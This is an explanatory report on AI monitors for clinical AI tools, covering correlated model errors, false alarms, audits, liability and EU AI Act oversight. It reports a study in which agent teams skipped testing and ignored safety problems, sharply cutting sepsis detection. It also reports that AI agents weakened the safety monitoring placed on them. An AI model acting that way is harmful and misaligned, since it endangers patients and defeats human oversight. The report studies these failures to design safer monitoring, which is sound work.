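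Some cases are hard for everyone. A bleed of a few millimetres may barely show on a CT scan, and a patient's mumbled answer may be unintelligible to any software. But shared difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the overlap in language models' mistakes. Kohli estimated how accurate the nine-judge panel would have been if the judges had been independent. The panel fell short of that estimate, and differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, accounted for only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset. However, this measure would miss items that are easy for people but hard for every model.

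How to catch a shared error depends on its cause. If two models make the same mistake because of their training, a differently trained model may catch it. But if a scan doesn't show a bleed clearly, another model reading the same scan probably won't help.

### AI teams in which each agent checks less

The calculations so far assume that adding a monitor doesn't change the primary model's error rate. This may not be true when AI agents work together, because an agent may check its own work less when others share the job.

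In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. On the test data, catching 95% of cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the models had to choose between safety and savings.

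In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

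The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they discovered the problem, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents ignored it or treated it as another agent's responsibility, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across all the models, differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

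Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it, worked much better, though how well it worked varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

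The link between these behaviours and the results was weaker in a second task, a news recommender. The researchers tested only Claude models, and the agents were building software together, not monitoring a clinical tool. Still, a hospital could face the same problem. Suppose an unmonitored agent makes 50 serious errors in 1,000 actions, and a monitor would catch half of its errors. If the agent checks its work less because the monitor is there and makes 100 errors, 50 still get through, as many as without the monitor.

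ARPA-H's programme partly avoids the type of team that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, because it gives one supervisory agent the explicit job of stopping unsafe actions. Developers could measure any remaining effect by comparing the treating agent's error rate with and without the supervisory agent.

### Making a monitor more independent

Using a monitor from a different model family is a partial remedy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a comparison of 37 models, says that checking by the same model or a close relative gains little because such checkers often accept wrong answers. Choosing a monitor from another company removes only a small part of the overlap in errors. On the larger of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 30 percentage points more often than chance. Coming from the same company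 added about 7 points, and having the same architecture added about 8.

Choosing models for their diversity may not help much either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the most varied groups of models with other groups of similar ability. Models in the varied groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference could be due to chance.

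Giving the monitor different evidence is more promising. A second model that uses the same recording as the AI scribe may invent the same metoprolol dose, but one that also checks the patient's medication list could catch the error. A monitor for a brain-bleed detector could compare the detector's answer with a later scan or the radiologist's report, though only after the first reading. The new evidence must be independent of the tool being checked, and the patient's record isn't if it already contains the wrong dose from the scribe's previous note.

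Wang and colleagues tried a version of this on unanimous answers. Their software searched for evidence against the answer, showed it to the model and asked again. The model abandoned 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and 3% to 6% of its right ones, depending on the test. At those rates, a model reviewing the 746 unanimous exam answers would abandon between 14 and 27 of the 100 wrong ones and roughly 20 to 35 of the 646 right ones. This could be useful for choosing answers for a doctor to check, but it would miss most of the errors.

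The new evidence also has to bear on the exact point in doubt. In the study of medical images, Jin, Zhao and colleagues hid the original answer and had the model solve the problem again. It repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. They did better by asking the model one narrow question about the point on which two possible answers disagreed, such as which side of the image a finding is on, without showing it either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones.

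It may also help to hide the primary model's conclusion from the monitor. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a pilot in which later checkers could see what earlier ones had concluded and simply agreed with them.

Fixed rules, such as UpDoc's limits on doses, aren't learned from the text a language model is trained on, so they don't inherit the model's misconceptions. But a rule isn't independent if it gets its facts, such as the patient's symptoms, from the primary model, because it will then rely on the same errors.

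People should also review a random sample of the outputs the monitor didn't flag. In the first example, where both systems are wrong 5% of the time, a sample of 300 would contain about one error if the systems' errors were independent, and about eight if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Reviewers should reach their own answers before seeing the two systems' answers, because otherwise they may copy the same mistake.

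Clinicians' mistakes aren't fully independent of the software's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that clinicians and models make mistakes for different reasons. Clinicians get tired, for example, whereas a model's accuracy can change when the same facts appear in a different order. But models learn largely from text that people wrote, and may have picked up the same misleading habits of thought. The paper therefore recommends measuring locally, on the same cases, how much clinicians' and models' mistakes overlap.

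### How much correlation is too much

A defender of monitors can argue that independence is an unfair standard, because even at a correlation of 0.5, the monitor in the first example flags 237 of 500 errors, and a hospital without one might catch none of them. In a medical example from *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a clinical AI system called Doctorina gave the wrong leading diagnosis in 27 cases, and at least one of the general-purpose language models in the study was right in 19 of them.

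This is a good reply, partly because a monitor only has to raise a doubt. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 98.4% of its legal questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Voting often discards a correct minority answer, while a monitor can pass the disagreement to a person. The person still has to work out which answer is right, and many disagreements will be false alarms.

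The more errors a hospital's clinicians catch without the monitor, the less correlation it can accept between the monitor's errors and the primary model's. To improve on the doctors in the study of AI-drafted messages, a monitor would have to flag about 37% of the errors. If the monitor and the primary model are each wrong 5% of the time, it can do that at any correlation below about 0.6. To improve on those in the intensive care study, it would have to flag 92%, which at the same error rates requires a correlation no higher than about 0.03. Based on the evidence from language models, a second model doing the same task is very unlikely to be that independent.

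The reply also depends on the monitor catching errors people would have missed. Suppose clinicians who review everything would find 167 of the 500 errors, and a monitor with a correlation of 0.5, which flags 237, is added to their review. If the two find errors independently, the monitor adds about 158. If it flags all 167 that the clinicians find, it adds only 70. The second figure may be closer to the truth for brain bleeds, since the smallest ones are hard for both radiologists and software to detect.

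## False alarms, responsibility and checking the monitor

A monitor can flag a dangerous error that both the primary model and the doctor would have missed, but the patient may still come to harm if the doctor dismisses the alarm. The fourth premise of the argument for monitors is that alarms lead people to make better decisions, without taking more time or producing more false alarms than a hospital can handle.

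Suppose a primary model produces 10,000 outputs a month and 2% of them are wrong. A monitor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs:

| | Output wrong | Output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 490 |
| No alarm | 40 | 9,310 |

Only about a quarter of the alarms identify real errors. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, staff will spend 32.5 hours a month on them, or about 12 minutes for every error they find. That is worthwhile for wrong doses but not for misspelt names.

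As the primary model improves, a larger share of the monitor's alarms will be false. If an update cuts the model's error rate to 0.5%, the same monitor will raise 40 true alarms and about 498 false ones, so only 7% will be right. For the same reason, the brain-bleed monitor's warnings about negative answers are mostly false when few patients have a bleed. A hospital should therefore redo this calculation after every update. It could also make the monitor less sensitive. If the monitor caught 60% of the original 200 errors and wrongly flagged 1% of correct outputs, more than half of its alarms would be right, but it would miss 80 errors instead of 40.

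### Alert fatigue

People who get too many false or trivial warnings start to ignore even the important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Price (2026) notes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that an alert that is useful in one hospital may only annoy staff in another with different routines. Price also cites an analysis of safety problems with AI devices reported to the FDA. Most were technical faults, but problems with how people used the device were four times as likely to harm a patient.

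If ten doctors share the 650 alarms in the example, each gets about three per working day, two of them false. Most doctors could probably tolerate that. But a hospital with a dozen AI tools, each with a similar monitor, would send every doctor nearly 40 alarms a day on top of the sepsis alerts and drug warnings they already receive. Someone has to keep track of the total, because each vendor sees only the alarms from its own tools.

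There is little direct evidence of how clinicians respond to AI monitors over months of use. The trial that showed physicians a traffic light based on other models' judgements supports the fourth premise, but with only six cases, physicians had little time to develop alert fatigue. Half the cases also contained planted errors, so a warning was much more likely to be justified than it would be in practice. In their policy brief on the brain-bleed monitor, Fang and colleagues warn that unnecessary alerts can undermine clinicians' trust if a hospital sets the thresholds too loosely.

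A hospital can check its own records for alarm fatigue. If doctors acted on 90% of true alarms in the first month and 60% in the sixth, the monitor is protecting fewer patients, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Interrupting doctors only for dangerous errors, and marking the rest in the margin, would help.

### When no alarm comes

In the example, 9,350 outputs get no alarm, and only 40 of them (0.43%) are wrong. A doctor who knows this has a sensible reason to read them less carefully, but may then miss some errors they would have caught before the hospital installed the monitor.

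The cost of relaxing depends on how good the doctors were to begin with. The table shows how many of the 200 errors they would correct if they had caught either a third or 80% of errors on their own:

| | Doctors who caught a third | Doctors who caught 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 67 | 160 |
| They correct 90% of flagged errors and read the rest as carefully as before | 157 | 176 |
| They correct 90% of flagged errors and stop reading the rest | 144 | 144 |
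| They correct half of the flagged errors and stop reading the rest | 80 | 80 |

Doctors who caught only a third of the errors do better with the monitor in every row, though only slightly if alert fatigue sets in. But those who caught 80% do worse once they stop reading unflagged outputs.

It seems likely, though uncertain, that doctors do relax. Fang and colleagues cite evidence that physicians are more likely to use an AI system's output when it comes with a clear measure of confidence. Similarly, the recruiters read CVs less carefully when they had a better AI. But neither finding is about a monitor that raises no alarm, which may reassure people less than an explicit signal that all is well.

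A hospital could test its doctors by planting a few faulty drafts that the monitor is known to miss, counting how many the doctors catch, and withdrawing the rest before they reach a patient. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

Few hospitals seem to measure human review this closely. Marcus Schabacker runs ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates medical device safety. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports his example of a clinician who must look at every X-ray an AI tool has interpreted. A brief glance satisfies the rule, but the hospital still doesn't know how often its reviewers catch serious errors.

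### Who checks the checker?

The argument's fifth premise is that people can check the monitor and that someone is responsible for it. The usual objection is that this leads to an infinite regress. If an AI tool is too unreliable to use without a monitor, and the monitor is also an AI tool, then the monitor needs its own monitor. And if people can check the monitor, why can't they check the primary model instead and do without the monitor?

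People can find out how often the monitor misses errors by checking a small random sample of the outputs it didn't flag. The Regulatory Review describes audits that Price has proposed for clinical AI in general, and these suit monitors just as well.

Suppose a share p of the unflagged outputs are wrong. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when:

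(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

If the auditors find no errors in 300 outputs, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged outputs are wrong. (For any sample with no errors, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.) In the example, 1% of 9,350 is about 93 missed errors. Since 160 alarms were right, the hospital can conclude at the same confidence level that the monitor catches at least 160 of 253 errors, or 63%, but the audit has not confirmed that it catches 80%.

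With 0.43% of the unflagged outputs wrong, a sample of 300 will contain at least one error about 72% of the time. If the auditors find exactly one, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

All this assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they notice only two-thirds, finding no errors in the sample shows only that fewer than about 1.5% of the unflagged outputs are wrong. If they catch only about a third, as the physicians who reviewed the AI-drafted messages did, the limit is 3%. Auditors therefore need more time than a doctor in clinic has, and more evidence, such as the recording of the visit and the patient's full record. At five minutes per output, 300 outputs take 25 hours. A second auditor can review some of them without seeing the first auditor's conclusions, which gives the hospital an idea of how many errors its auditors miss.

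So the regress ends with people who can still make mistakes. That seems acceptable, because they have a much smaller job than the doctors had and the hospital can measure how well they do it. But the audit result applies only to the version of the software and the kind of patients in the sample. It goes out of date, so the hospital has to repeat the audit.

### Errors too rare for a sample

Suppose that two of the 9,350 unflagged outputs contain an error that could kill someone. A random sample of 300 has only about a 6% chance of including either of them. The hospital will probably miss both and be reassured by the correct conclusion that fewer than 1% of outputs are wrong. To be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than one unflagged output in 5,000, it would need to audit about 15,000 outputs and find none, which is more than the model produces in a month.

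Auditors can improve their chances by looking where grave errors are likely. Suppose 500 of the unflagged outputs concern insulin, opioids or blood thinners, and both deadly errors are among them. If the auditors draw their 300 from those 500, they have an 84% chance of finding at least one. But they will learn almost nothing about the other 8,850 outputs, so the hospital still needs some general sampling. The hospital can also feed dangerous errors to the monitor offline and count how many it flags. This is safe and inexpensive, but it covers only errors that somebody has thought of.

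For the others, hospitals depend on people to notice and report problems. A mistake that happens at one hospital every few years might appear every month in a national collection of reports.

### Reports to ECRI and the FDA

ECRI has run a confidential reporting network for problems with medical technology since 1972, and has now extended it to AI. Clinicians and hospitals can report a suspected AI error for free, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider risk, ECRI warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

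ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These shares of respondents don't measure how often AI tools are wrong, and ECRI doesn't explain how it chose the people it surveyed. But with so many respondents unsure whether they had seen an AI error, many errors probably never get reported.

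The FDA's database has the same weakness and several others. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving their devices. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and individual clinicians and patients need not report anything. According to Price, manufacturers submit almost 97% of all device reports, and nearly a third of reports arrive late, usually by more than six months. Boris Babic and colleagues examined the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found that 98% concerned five products. Most reports described the problem only as a "malfunction".

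A monitor's failure to flag an error is especially likely to go unrecorded in these systems. If a monitor misses a wrong dose and the patient recovers after a few bad days, staff may attribute those days to the illness. Even when someone notices the wrong dose, staff may blame the AI tool that suggested it and not mention the monitor in their report. A field on the reporting form for whether a monitor had checked the output would help.

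The FDA seems to want something more systematic. Health Data Management reports that Schabacker announced a contract in November 2026 for ECRI to help the agency develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or names.

### Who should run the monitor

Vendors can monitor their own products with data from many hospitals. But a vendor may lose sales if it reports a serious fault, and it can choose thresholds that make its product look good. Fang and colleagues still want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment.

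A hospital has less reason to exaggerate how well the product works and can more easily find out what happened to its patients. It also knows how many alarms its staff can handle. But it often lacks money. Price writes that insurers rarely pay for the infrastructure that continuous monitoring requires, so poorer hospitals can't afford it and richer ones have little incentive to build it. Price cites an estimate that validating a single kidney tool and fitting it into a hospital's work cost $90,000. Price suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the big American public insurance programmes, could pay for the use of AI on condition that hospitals share data on how it performs.

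An accrediting body could check that hospitals are monitoring their AI. The American College of Radiology already accredits imaging departments and is developing a similar process for AI, and Fang and colleagues want it to include real-time monitoring. They built one of the leading monitors, so they aren't neutral about whether hospitals should have one, but their reason for involving an outsider is sound. Vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work, and may be more willing to tell a certifying body than to tell every customer. However, a monitor can fail overnight, and accreditors typically visit only every few years.

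A regulator can compel vendors to act and spot faults that affect many hospitals, but it is too removed from daily care to handle individual alarms as they occur. In autumn 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on measuring AI devices in real use, including how to combine human and automated monitoring. Its standards would apply directly only to medical devices, though Price expects them to influence other tools.

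The most workable arrangement is probably to split the work between the vendor, the hospital and an outside body. The vendor would give the hospital access to the outputs and warn it of updates. The hospital would set the thresholds, respond to alarms and pay for the audits. The outside body would inspect the audits and collect the results. A small clinic can't do the hospital's part alone and would have to share a service with others.

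Whoever runs the monitor, someone in the hospital has to be able to act on its alarms. Schabacker wants the question "Who has the authority?" settled before a tool goes live. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding the tool at once, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. Using a monitor adds a fourth decision, whether the primary model should keep running if the monitor breaks down. Staff could easily mistake a crashed monitor for one that has found no errors, because neither raises alarms. Sending the monitor a known error every morning would show whether it is still working.

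The monitored system should also be unable to interfere with its monitor. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened the safety monitoring placed on them.

### Is a monitor a medical device?

In American law, a medical device includes anything intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, as well as any "component, part, or accessory". Price calls the boundaries for AI complex, contested and changing. The answer probably depends on what the monitor does:

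- A monitor that reads brain scans and tells a radiologist to doubt a result is very likely a device, because it analyses medical images.
- A supervisory agent that blocks prescriptions is probably a device too, or part of one, since it helps to determine the patient's treatment.
- A language model that compares a draft note with the record is harder to classify. It might be exempt if it shows the doctor the conflicting passages, or if its purpose is purely clerical.
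- A chart of weekly agreement rates for a hospital's quality committee has the best claim to be outside the definition, because nobody uses it to treat a particular patient.

Regulation would give buyers some assurance that the monitor works, but it could make the monitor slower to adjust. A monitor needs new thresholds when its patients or its primary model change, and significant changes to a device usually require a new submission to the FDA. Price describes an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer's original application describes future changes and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Changes to a monitor's thresholds seem well suited to such a plan.

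### Liability for an ignored or absent alarm

Courts seem to have had few chances to rule on AI monitors, so a lawyer would have to argue from general negligence principles. Under those principles, a clinician may be liable for trusting a tool or for ignoring it.

If a monitor flags a wrong dose, the doctor dismisses the alarm and the patient is harmed, the hospital's log will show that the doctor was warned. The doctor's best defence is a good reason for dismissing the alarm, such as a recent blood test that seemed to justify the dose. Arguing that most alarms are false is less persuasive, because when a quarter of them are right, the doctor has ample reason to spend three minutes checking. But if only 1% were right and the whole department had stopped reading them, much of the blame might shift to the hospital for leaving the monitor in that state.

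If the monitor misses an error and hospital policy still requires doctors to review every output, the doctor is in much the same position as if there were no monitor. If the policy tells doctors to review only flagged outputs, the doctor has followed it, and the hospital will have to justify the policy with local tests and audits. The vendor may also be liable if it promised that the monitor would catch that type of error. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that leaving final responsibility with the physician poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology. This is especially true if the hospital has told the physician not to review unflagged outputs.

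Both cases would depend on records that many hospitals don't keep. In a European Commission forum discussion, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show six months later what a clinician saw before overriding an AI recommendation, which model version produced it, and whether there was still time to intervene. A log that records only "alarm dismissed" contains none of this information. Hospitals should settle these matters in the contract and the policy before they switch the monitor on.

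### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Could a hospital meet this requirement with an automated monitor?

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. The text on the Commission's *Article 26* page requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

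A monitor alone can't satisfy the Act, which requires oversight by natural persons. But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output of a medical AI system. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Legislators could have required the same for medical AI but didn't. For other systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and developers can build some of the measures into the product. A monitor that alerts a competent person in time to intervene could plausibly be one of those measures.

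"Human on the loop" review may therefore comply if the person really can step in, but a looser arrangement probably wouldn't. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary published by In Principle, describes a "human in command" model in which people decide whether to use a system but don't necessarily monitor what it does in individual cases. That model is hard to reconcile with the power to reverse an output in a particular situation. An agent that changed doses within a second and told a clinician the next morning would also be hard to defend.

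In Phiri's discussion, contributors disagree about how far automation can go. Remy Wehrung expects organisations to rely on AI agents to verify that human oversight remains available and effective. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that such agents can confirm that a review took place but can't supply the clinician's reasons if nobody recorded them. These are personal opinions with no legal force, but Shiraki's point seems right.

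A monitor may also create new duties for the hospital. Under Article 26, if an organisation has reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use of the system. A hospital whose monitor confirms 160 errors a month will find it hard to argue that it had no reason for concern.

The monitor itself may count as high-risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A supervisory agent that stops dangerous prescriptions fits that description well, so it could be high-risk if it forms part of a regulated medical device. Because the provider defines the purpose, some vendors may be tempted to market their monitors as efficiency tools instead.

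None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives medical devices as an example of these products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may affect some public hospitals.

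The rules for medical devices could change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that in December 2025 the Commission proposed making the EU's medical device law the main framework for these products. The European Parliament's health committee has since backed a version that largely keeps the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.
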